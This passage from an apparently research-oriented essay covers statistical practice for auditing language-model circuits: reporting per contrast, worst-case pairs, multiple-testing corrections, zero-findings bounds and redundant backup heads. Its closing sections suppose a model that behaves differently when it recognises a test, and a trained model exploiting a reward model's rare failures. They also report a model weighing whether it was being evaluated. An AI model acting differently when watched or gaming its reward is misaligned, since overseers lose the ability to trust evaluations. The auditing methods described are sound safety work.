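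The studies on each side varied different things. Both Makou and colleagues and Pomerants and colleagues changed the material but always made the same edit, removing the clue that a sequence had occurred before. If that edit engages the same computation each time, we would expect broad transfer. The agreement templates changed different nouns in different places, and their circuits differed. The evidence for a single computation is therefore strong for contrasts that change the same information in different material. It doesn't extend to contrasts that change different information. For those, these studies show transfer between only one pair of prompts, and it failed in one direction.

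For an audit, finding every part can matter more than deciding whether the parts form one mechanism or several. If a developer finds K and P and disables only P, the behaviour continues through Q. The developer needed to know about Q whether or not it counts as a separate mechanism, and a single search would not have revealed it.

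## Should results be averaged or reported contrast by contrast?

A researcher can publish a full table of effects, with a row for each component and a column for each contrast family, instead of averaging each component's effects into one score. Researchers who test a circuit under several families can likewise average its faithfulness scores or report them separately.

### The case for one number

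If two circuit-finding methods each do better on some of 20 families, an average shows which did better overall. The average is also less noisy than the result for a single family. If each family's mean effect has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the average over 20 families has a standard error of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. If researchers fix the list of families in advance, they also can't improve the average by leaving out families with poor results.

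The MIB benchmark relies on these advantages. Mueller and colleagues fix the mapping from each input to its corrupted counterpart, so every submission faces the same contrasts. They also keep a private test set, which for indirect object identification contains names and objects absent from the public data. They measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and summarise the results in two scores. The performance score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so circuits that do the task well score higher. The distance score is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best and a circuit that outperforms the model is counted as being in error.

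A fixed mapping makes scores comparable, but the scores describe only the contrasts in that mapping. Searches that used MIB's own corrupted inputs produced better-scoring circuits than searches that used mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected, because searching with the benchmark's inputs more closely resembles the evaluation.

MIB also reports a separate score for each model and task, which can show when a difference in averages comes from a single combination. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, one entry had an average distance score of 0.080 across nine combinations of model and task, against 0.047 for a standard gradient-based method, where lower is better (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The whole difference comes from multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where the entry scored 0.45 and the standard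 method 0.14. Without that combination, the averages are 0.034 and 0.035.

### The worst of a million pairs

An average can also hide failures on individual inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. The circuits were for indirect object identification, completing code documentation (the docstring task), and naming a year later than a given one. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. They patched everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

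Crossing the inputs freely meant that the two prompts in a pair could differ in more than the original studies had allowed. For indirect object identification, the original pairs kept the same place and object and changed only the names. So the study also drew a million pairs under the original rules:

| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
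|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For indirect object identification, switching from free pairing back to the original pairing cut the mean to about a ninth but the maximum by only 40 per cent. The typical pair was unremarkable under the original pairing, but the worst was 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the worst freely paired case, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them".

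A romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, appeared in six of the ten worst freely paired cases. Chance would give two or three, since the dataset had eight objects. But four of the six share one clean sentence, which weakens the evidence. Under the original pairing, the ten worst cases all have different clean sentences, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. However, all ten also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", and in four of them the giver is called Rachel, so the romantic objects may not be what makes these cases bad. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the freely paired cases by object, kisses and necklaces still did especially badly at the extremes, as did some other objects. They suggest that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify those parts.

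The other two circuits failed differently. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases had the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter named "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. That looks more like spoofing, in Li and Janson's sense, than a gap in the circuit. For the year task, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases, so even its largest divergences mattered little. A report of the maximum should therefore show the pair that produced it. The maximum also depends on a single pair, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report high percentiles too, with a formula for how many pairs these require.

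### What later studies found

Later work has mostly looked for groups of inputs where circuits fail, rather than single worst pairs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, separated the prompts that the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. They then counted how often each circuit chose the same answer as the model. These are the results for two circuits that researchers had found by hand:

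| Circuit and ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, mean | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Indirect object, resample | 0.64 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Docstring, mean | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, resample | 0.77 | 47.2% | 38.9% |

Errors on indirect object identification are rare. In one test set the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with the model 99 per cent of the time. A report should give both percentages, not just the gap between them. In the docstring rows, resampling narrows the gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly because the circuit gets worse on the prompts that the model answers correctly.

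Zhang and colleagues found much of the missing computation by searching for attention heads to add at particular token positions. With 63 additions, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a high score on a mixed dataset can conceal two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding prompts, which ask what a certain box contains, and found a single circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding. The circuit found using addition alone scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on binding, and the circuit found using binding alone scored 0.60 on binding but 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit apparently did well on both tasks because it included parts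 of both mechanisms.

They also compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than the noise level they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer weakened as the positions got further apart, which an average over positions would hide.

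A single score can rank circuits in the wrong order. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) altered known circuits to make competitors of the same size, then checked whether the circuit that better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts also scored higher on faithfulness. In comparisons with the known circuit for indirect object identification, the worse circuit scored higher 33.9 per cent of the time with mean ablation and 3.9 per cent with zero ablation. Resampling also produced some wrong rankings.

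### Dividing by a small effect

Some alarming scores on single prompts are products of the formula. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1. Since faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, a small discrepancy becomes an enormous ratio when the full model's effect is close to zero:

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Discrepancy | Unfaithfulness |
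|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.30 | +0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 | 10 |

The circuit is closest to the model on prompt 3, but that prompt has by far the worst score and raises the average to 3.4.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness rose from 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 with a larger one. Across prompts, unfaithfulness tended to be highest where the full model's effect was near zero, while the discrepancy tended to grow with that effect. This remained true when they found a separate circuit for every prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts wasn't the main cause.

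They therefore recommend adding up the effects before dividing, which gives the same result as Wang and colleagues' method of dividing the averages. In the example, the circuit's total is 6.12 and the model's is 6.02, for an unfaithfulness of 0.02. This understates the circuit's errors, because the positive and negative discrepancies nearly cancel. Adding up their absolute values gives 0.90/6.02, or 0.15, which describes all three prompts better. Some studies still average the ratios, including *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which examines models that read both text and images.

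This argument applies to the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues reported for single prompts, but not to the 2024 worst cases. In those cases the model clearly favoured one output, and KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect. However, rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero and make the KL divergence infinite, as Wu and colleagues saw in Pythia-160M.

Summing before dividing also gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer, and its errors may be concentrated there. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers for which the model's preference was equally weak. On difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges reproduced 80 per cent of all the model's correct answers, but only 47 per cent of those with a weak preference and 55 per cent of the errors. Weak preferences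 therefore explain some of the circuit's difficulty in reproducing errors. For indirect object identification, however, the circuit still reproduced errors less often than correct answers with equally weak preferences. Faithfulness there was 0.96 even though the circuit failed to reproduce most of the errors, so prompts should not be left out of the report just because their effects are small.

### When a table contains thousands of tests

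A larger table of results is likely to contain more false positives. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one under 20 contrasts requires 2,880 tests. If no head had any effect, about 144 of these tests would still pass a 5 per cent significance threshold. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they map connections between neurons. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons and estimates that this threshold would produce about 316 false positives.

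*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes two kinds of correction. The stricter kind limits the chance of even one false positive. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/2,880, or about 0.000017.

The other kind limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies

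p(i) ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

where i is its position in the list and m is the number of tests. That result and all those before it pass. For example, if the 288th p-value is 0.005, all 288 pass, and on average no more than about 14 of them should be false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related. Tests of one head under 20 contrasts may be related in other ways, especially if they share clean prompts. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any relationship but divides the threshold by a further 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 2,880 tests that sum is about 8.5, so the 288th p-value would have to be below 0.0006.

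Stricter thresholds make an audit much more likely to miss real effects. A head whose true effect is three times the standard error of its estimate has an 85 per cent chance of passing the uncorrected threshold, but only about a 10 per cent chance after a Bonferroni correction. If an auditor applies this correction and reports that nothing passed, that result mostly reflects the test's lower sensitivity.

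Testing in two stages avoids much of this loss. An auditor can use a lenient threshold to pick candidates, then test only those on fresh pairs. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 instead of 0.000017. Fresh pairs are fairly easy to get with contrast families, since the same rule can generate as many as the auditor needs. They also correct the winner's curse, in which the largest effects in a first sample tend to be overestimates.

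In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) followed this approach for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, but with zero ablation instead of patching. The task was to continue a repeated list of words. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random sets of heads. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. Comparing with other heads is a better test than comparing with zero, because few heads have an effect of exactly zero, so almost any head would pass with enough data.

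Huang also asked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The first run gave weak evidence that they did, with an estimated difference of 0.14 (p = 0.078). In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the estimated difference fell to 0.06 (p = 0.274).

### Keeping only the consistent edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), used variation between samples to choose which edges to keep. They scored every edge on 10 samples from the same task. In GPT-2 small, 9.1 per cent of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. They then bootstrapped the training data, calculated an interval for each edge's mean score, and kept an edge only if its whole interval lay on one side of a threshold.

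On the validation data, this filter improved the performance score in all six combinations of model and task, but it worsened the distance score in four of them, in one case from 0.025 to 0.285. Keeping only consistent edges seems to help find parts that support the behaviour, but it can make the circuit match the model less closely.

The intervals are also too narrow. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of an edge's score, but Nikankin and colleagues divide it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. With 10 samples, this makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. Drawing more bootstrap samples would narrow it further without adding any data.

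Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges may stop parts with strong but erratic effects from distorting the circuit. Those parts deserve attention in an audit. An edge whose effect changes sign between prompts may be noise, or it may support the behaviour on some inputs and suppress it on others, as component C does in the toy model. Separate intervals for each family can distinguish these two cases, which bootstrapping a mixed dataset can't do.

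### A usable report

For each component, a report can give the effect under every family with an interval, the spread between families and the worst case. Here is an invented example for one attention head:

| Family | Pairs | Mean effect | 95% interval | Largest single effect | Partially pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names | 160 | −0.70 | −0.90 to −0.50 | −3.9 | −0.66 |
| Use new names | 160 | −0.45 | −0.65 to −0.25 | −3.6 | −0.46 |
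| Reverse the word order | 160 | −0.25 | −0.45 to −0.05 | −3.3 | −0.30 |
| Change the object | 10 | −0.90 | −1.68 to −0.12 | −3.1 | −0.58 |

The four means have a standard deviation of 0.28, but more than half of their variance comes from sampling error. The last family has the largest mean effect, and its interval is by far the widest because it has only ten pairs.

Partial pooling takes this into account by moving each family's mean towards the overall mean:

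pooled effect = overall mean + w × (family mean − overall mean), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the family's mean, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between families, which researchers estimate from the data. In the example, τ is about 0.2 and the overall mean, which gives precise families more weight, is −0.50. A family with 160 pairs has a standard error of 0.1, so its estimate keeps 80 per cent of its distance from that mean, while the family with ten pairs has a standard error of 0.4 and its estimate keeps 20 per cent. After pooling, swapping the names has the largest estimated effect.

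Pooling usually makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it tends to obscure the rare exception that an audit is looking for. If changing the object does engage a separate mechanism, pooling has hidden most of the evidence for it. The report should therefore keep the unpooled estimate as a reason to draw more pairs. With 160 pairs, the object-change family's estimate would keep the same share of its distance from the overall average as the other families' estimates do.

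Treating pairs as independent samples can also exaggerate precision. The million pairs in the 2024 study came from only 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, so its statistical guarantees are based on 1,000 independent samples. Bootstrapping whole inputs instead of pairs avoids this mistake.

Finally, the report should list the contrasts that the researchers tried and dropped. If a component does nothing and they test it under 20 independent contrasts, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one result passes the 5 per cent threshold. Readers who see only that result can't correct for the other 19. Researchers can have good reasons to drop a contrast, such as the model being unable to do the task on those prompts, and can record each reason in a line. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does something similar for its 18 results, which cover six models and three interventions.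 Fourteen passed after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the paper lists the other four in the same table with a reason for each, such as a score already at its ceiling.

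## How many contrasts bound what an audit missed?

Suppose an auditor draws n contrasts independently from a declared distribution, patches the model under each one and finds no sign of a mechanism. With 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/n of the contrasts in that distribution would reveal it. With 300 contrasts, the bound is 1 per cent. If patching detects the mechanism in only half the contrasts that engage it, the bound on the share that engage it doubles to 2 per cent.

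The auditor declares a distribution by writing down the contrast families, the share of pairs each family supplies and the rule for drawing a pair. They also decide beforehand what counts as a finding, such as a change of more than 0.5 in the logit difference, because nearly every component has some small effect.

### Where the 3 comes from

Let q be the share of contrasts that would reveal the mechanism. A random contrast misses it with probability 1 − q, so n independent contrasts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 per cent and n is 300, that probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. A larger q would make an empty result even less likely. The 95 per cent limit is the value of q at which the probability is exactly 0.05:

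q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Contrasts with no findings | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The exact formula appears in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-written text. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human document in 1,000, a tester must check 2,995 human documents without a false alarm.

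The probability that the mechanism is rare also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so the 95 per cent is not that probability. Suppose the auditor thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the model had a mechanism that 1 per cent of contrasts would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance that it had none. After 300 contrasts with no findings, the chance that the model has the mechanism is 31 per cent. If the auditor had started at 50 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent.

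The auditor also has to fix n in advance and report the first result. Someone who starts again with fresh contrasts after every finding will eventually get an audit that finds nothing. If 1 per cent of contrasts reveal a mechanism, there is an even chance that at least one of 14 audits of 300 contrasts will miss it. Contrasts that the auditor picks because they look difficult may find a mechanism sooner, but they don't count towards n because they aren't random draws.

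An audit designed to rule out common mechanisms can easily miss rarer ones. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes an audit of AI research agents that checks whether fresh runs can recover a result by another route. To be 99 per cent confident that any such route works less than 5 per cent of the time, the auditors needed 90 independent runs with no success, and they planned 96. No number of failed runs can prove that no other route exists. A route that works 1 per cent of the time would still fail in all 96 runs 38 per cent of the time.

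If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small produces a finding under any of 300 contrasts, a single bound covers them all, and at most 1 per cent of contrasts would produce a finding for any of the heads. More often, some heads do have effects and the auditor wants a separate bound for each of the others. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does this for systems that shortlist candidates, by applying a Bonferroni correction to a list of statements fixed in advance. Applied to 144 heads, the correction raises the number of contrasts needed for a 1 per cent bound from 299 to 793. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements.

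### Dividing by sensitivity

An auditor usually wants to bound the share of contrasts that engage the mechanism, which may be larger than the share that reveal it. If p is the share that engage it and s is the sensitivity, then q = p × s, so

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

With 300 contrasts and no findings, the bound depends on sensitivity as follows:

| Sensitivity | Bound on the share that engage the mechanism |
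|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100%, which is no bound at all |

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long.

An auditor can estimate sensitivity by training a known mechanism into a copy of the model. If patching detects it on all of 20 random contrasts that engage it, applying the zero-findings calculation to misses gives a sensitivity of at least 86 per cent, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After 300 contrasts with no findings, the bound on p is then about 1.2 per cent. This bound holds with only 90 per cent confidence, because each of the two estimates has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. It also applies to a real mechanism only if that mechanism is at least as easy to detect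 as the planted one.

An average sensitivity over many mechanisms can mislead. Suppose patching always detects half of a model's mechanisms and never detects the other half. Dividing by the average sensitivity of 0.5 gives a bound of 2 per cent, but the correct bound is 1 per cent for the detectable mechanisms, and there is no bound for the rest. Dividing by s is safe only if s is the sensitivity for the mechanism in question, or a lower limit that holds for all the mechanisms of interest.

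### Redundant parts and backups

Some mechanisms are hard to detect on any contrast because no single component is necessary. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still break without either one of the rocks, so someone who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither matters. Similarly, when two components can each produce the full output, noising one at a time shows no effect, as in the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda described.

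In another version of the example, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would break the bottle only if hers were stopped. Backup heads work similarly. When researchers zeroed the three main Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing one head at a time therefore understates the importance of both groups. These experiments replaced activations with zero, so the figures could differ when activations come from another input.

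Adding contrasts does not always help an audit find what it missed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing. While the main components are intact, the two can have the same activations and gradients, and no effect when removed. The audit's sensitivity for that backup is then zero, whether it uses 300 contrasts or three million.

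Removing the main components first reveals the backup, but the auditor has to know which ones to remove. When the study removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage and sat at similar depths, the ranking of backups scored about 0.40, which is below chance, compared with 0.94 for the right three. An auditor who has found nothing has no main components to start from. They could test heads in pairs, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, and this would still miss a group in which any one of three heads is enough.

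Mueller suggests searching step by step for groups of components, and varying the intervention as well as the input. For example, researchers can insert a high activation where a component is normally inactive, which may produce the behaviour even if removing the component never stops it. More varied data can also help. If one component responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, either may make the model predict a country's name, so they will look redundant on prompts that contain both. Adding prompts would separate them only if some contained just one kind of term.

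It isn't clear how often complete redundancy occurs. Backup heads are well documented, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in which several components of a large language model were active at the same time and each was sufficient on its own. The effects of similar components usually add together, so each component has a measurable effect. Mueller still doesn't think that missing a few components is harmless. Models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and an audit would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

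The choice of output measure can also lower sensitivity. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computed that feature. When Mueller measured the feature's activation instead of the model's final output, the analysis found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. They had been left out of the circuit because their effects on the final output were too small. Measuring intermediate steps can therefore reveal more of a mechanism, but keeping every local effect would soon make the circuit too large to understand.

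### When patching and ablation disagree

Sensitivity also depends on whether the auditor patches a component or removes it. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that the two methods can give opposite results for every component in a group. In the simplest case, the model adds the contributions of two components to get a score, then answers "no" if the score is negative and "yes" if it is positive. Each component contributes −0.5 on the clean input and +1 on the corrupted input.

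| Change to the clean run | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch either component | +0.5 | Yes |
| Remove either component | −0.5 | No |

Patching a component moves the score by the difference between its contributions on the clean and counterfactual inputs, which is 1.5. Removing it moves the score by the size of its contribution on the clean input, which is 0.5. Neither effect limits how large the other can be. For example, a component that contributes the same amount on both inputs has no effect when patched, but removing it could still change the answer.

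If a finding means a changed answer, patching has a sensitivity of 1 in this example and removal has a sensitivity of 0, however many contrasts of this kind the auditor runs. Removal's sensitivity is 0 partly because of how a finding is defined. Removing either component halves the score, so an auditor who measured the score would detect the effect.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on a synthetic recall task. Patching the output of one MLP layer changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases, but 57 per cent of answers were still correct after the directions involved were removed from that layer's weights. The proof assumes that components simply add together, and the experiment edited weights instead of activations, so neither shows how large the gap is in a big language model. They do show that a negative result under one intervention is weak evidence about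 the other, and an auditor who can run both should report both.

### Bounding a circuit's worst errors

An audit may test a proposed circuit instead of searching for a hidden mechanism. Each contrast then gives an error, such as the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. The auditor can use the largest error in the sample to bound the error on all but a small share of contrasts. If the worst of 300 independent contrasts has an error of 4, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 1 per cent of the distribution has a larger error.

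Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for percentiles. To get an upper bound on percentile p, they sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

(p + ε) × n, rounded up

where ε is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least that many errors fall below the true percentile. Each error does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of failure. For 95 per cent confidence, the required samples are:

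| Percentile to bound | Margin | Independent contrasts | Error to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 4 points | 59 | The largest |
| 95th | 1 point | 1,282 | The 52nd largest |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 1,049 | The 6th largest |

The row with 59 contrasts repeats the zero-findings bound, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With so few contrasts, the largest error may be far above the 95th percentile. A sample of 1,282 allows a margin of one percentage point, so the reported error is usually close to the 96th percentile. The exact calculation is worth doing because Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, would require 14,979 contrasts for the same guarantee.

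A percentile bound puts no limit on the errors above it. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the circuit for indirect object identification under the original pairing rules, the 99th percentile of the divergence across pairs was 2.49 and the 99.9th was 3.85. The largest divergence was 8.83, more than three times the 99th percentile.

### Why a million pairs can be worth a thousand

These sample sizes assume independent contrasts, but the million freely paired cases in the adversarial study came from crossing 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones. Suppose a mechanism responds to something that occurs in one clean prompt in 2,000. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 clean prompts contains it, in which case none of the million pairs does either. A million independently drawn pairs would include about 500 whose clean prompt contains it.

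The same limit applies to averages. Suppose the effect on a pair has three independent sources of variation: the clean input, the corrupted input and the particular combination. The variance of the average over all the crossed pairs is

clean variance / 1,000 + corrupted variance / 1,000 + combination variance / 1,000,000

Only the last part benefits from having a million pairs. If all three variances are 1, the standard error is 0.045, the same as for about 1,500 independent pairs.

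Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously count the crossed pairs as only 1,000. This gives them 92 per cent confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile with a margin of one point, and 93 per cent confidence in a bound on the 99th with a margin of half a point. When they tested the original pairing rules, they drew the million pairs independently, which gave them 98.9 per cent confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of only 0.05 points.

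Contrasts can also depend on one another in less obvious ways. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns that the zero-event formula can fail when documents share an author or descend from the same prompt. If an auditor asks a language model to reword ten prompts 30 times each, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than ten independent contrasts.

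### More families or more pairs?

Pairs from one contrast family also have a common source. Suppose an auditor draws K families at random and n pairs from each. The effect on any pair is the overall mean, plus a deviation for its family, plus a deviation for the pair itself. Averaging over all the pairs gives

variance of the overall mean = between-family variance / K + within-family variance / (K × n)

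More pairs per family reduce only the second part. With both variances equal to 1 and a total of 10,000 pairs, the standard error depends heavily on how many families they come from:

| Families | Pairs per family | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.033 |

Even an unlimited number of pairs from ten families would leave the standard error at 0.316. In this example, 10,000 pairs from ten families give about the same standard error as 20 pairs, each from a different randomly chosen family.

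The number of families matters even more for the zero-findings bound. Suppose a mechanism responds to every pair in some families and to none in the others. If an audit of ten random families finds nothing, the exact formula with n = 10 gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the share of families that the mechanism responds to. An auditor who wrongly counted the 10,000 pairs as independent would report 0.03 per cent. With 100 families of 100 pairs, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

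Several pairs per family are still useful when a mechanism responds to only some of them. If it responds to 5 per cent of the pairs in a family, ten pairs have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one that it responds to, and 100 pairs have a 99 per cent chance. More pairs therefore make the test more sensitive within each family, but the number of families limits how widely the result applies. The best way to divide a fixed budget depends partly on how much work it takes to build each new family.

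Méloux and colleagues measured how much effects vary within a family of contrasts in real models. For exact edge effects, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, in which case 100 independent pairs estimate the mean effect with a standard error of 5 per cent of its value. When they used a fast gradient approximation instead of exact patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take more than 400 pairs. They used one kind of contrast per task, so their figures don't show how much effects vary between families.

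The between-family part matters only if the conclusion covers families outside the sample. If an auditor cares about only the ten families tested, the choice of families adds no uncertainty, and the standard error in the example above is 0.01 instead of 0.316. To generalise beyond the ten, the auditor needs to have drawn them at random from a larger list or from a program that generates families. Researchers usually think up their own families, and the formula can't show that these represent the ones they didn't think of.

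### Estimating what remains unseen

Many audits do find something, and the auditor then wants to know how much else there is to find. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of finding that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next contrast reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / n

Suppose an auditor draws 200 families at random and one contrast from each. The contrasts reveal nine kinds of mechanism, four of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next contrast will reveal a tenth kind is 4/200, or 2 per cent.

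The estimate works because each contrast in the sample can stand in for the next one. A contrast would have revealed something new to an auditor who had seen only the other 199 if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample. This is true of four of the 200 contrasts, or 2 per cent. That figure is rough, because chance could easily have made the count two or seven.

The Good–Turing estimate can show that unseen mechanisms together affect many contrasts, even when each mechanism is rare. Suppose a model has 100 rare mechanisms, each revealed by a different 0.1 per cent of contrasts. After 200 contrasts, an auditor will have seen about 18 of them, 16 exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is 16/200, or 8 per cent, and the 82 unseen mechanisms account for about 8 per cent of contrasts. The zero-findings bound for any one of them, specified in advance, is 1.5 per cent. That bound is correct for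 each mechanism but doesn't measure how many others there are.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the auditor decides that two findings are of the same kind. Makou and colleagues found 75 copying circuits. The estimate for these is close to 100 per cent if every distinct set of edges counts as a new kind, because nearly every circuit then appears only once, but it is close to zero if circuits that transfer count as the same kind. The estimate also can't account for mechanisms that patching never detects, such as a fully hidden backup.

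### The distribution has to be the right one

These bounds apply only to the distribution that the auditor declared. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The auditor draws 300 contrasts that add or remove phrases such as "this is an evaluation", and finds nothing. The 1 per cent bound is correct for that distribution, but if the model recognises tests by the layout of the files it receives, no contrast in the distribution would reveal the mechanism.

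A distribution can include the right contrasts but give them the wrong weights. A family that makes up 0.5 per cent of the distribution's pairs might represent half of the prompts the model receives in use. An audit of 300 contrasts drawn at random from that distribution would have a 22 per cent chance of missing the family.

A distribution can also be too narrow. Drawing a million pairs independently from the indirect object dataset gives a very precise bound for prompts about its eight objects, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso think it plausible that the circuit would do very badly on prompts about other objects.

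They also point out that some processes search for rare failures. For example, researchers might edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, so that it better reflects human values. Even if they confirm that the edit works on 99 per cent of random inputs, the model being trained is rewarded for whatever scores well, so it may learn to produce inputs from the remaining 1 per cent.

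## How varied must the contrasts be?

Patching misses any component that responds only to something the contrast set never varies, so an auditor needs to know what all the prompts have in common. This is harder than listing how they differ. The prompts may share features that nobody chose deliberately, such as being in English or reading as if a researcher wrote them.

### When every prompt looks like a test

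The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In 96 per cent of episodes in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

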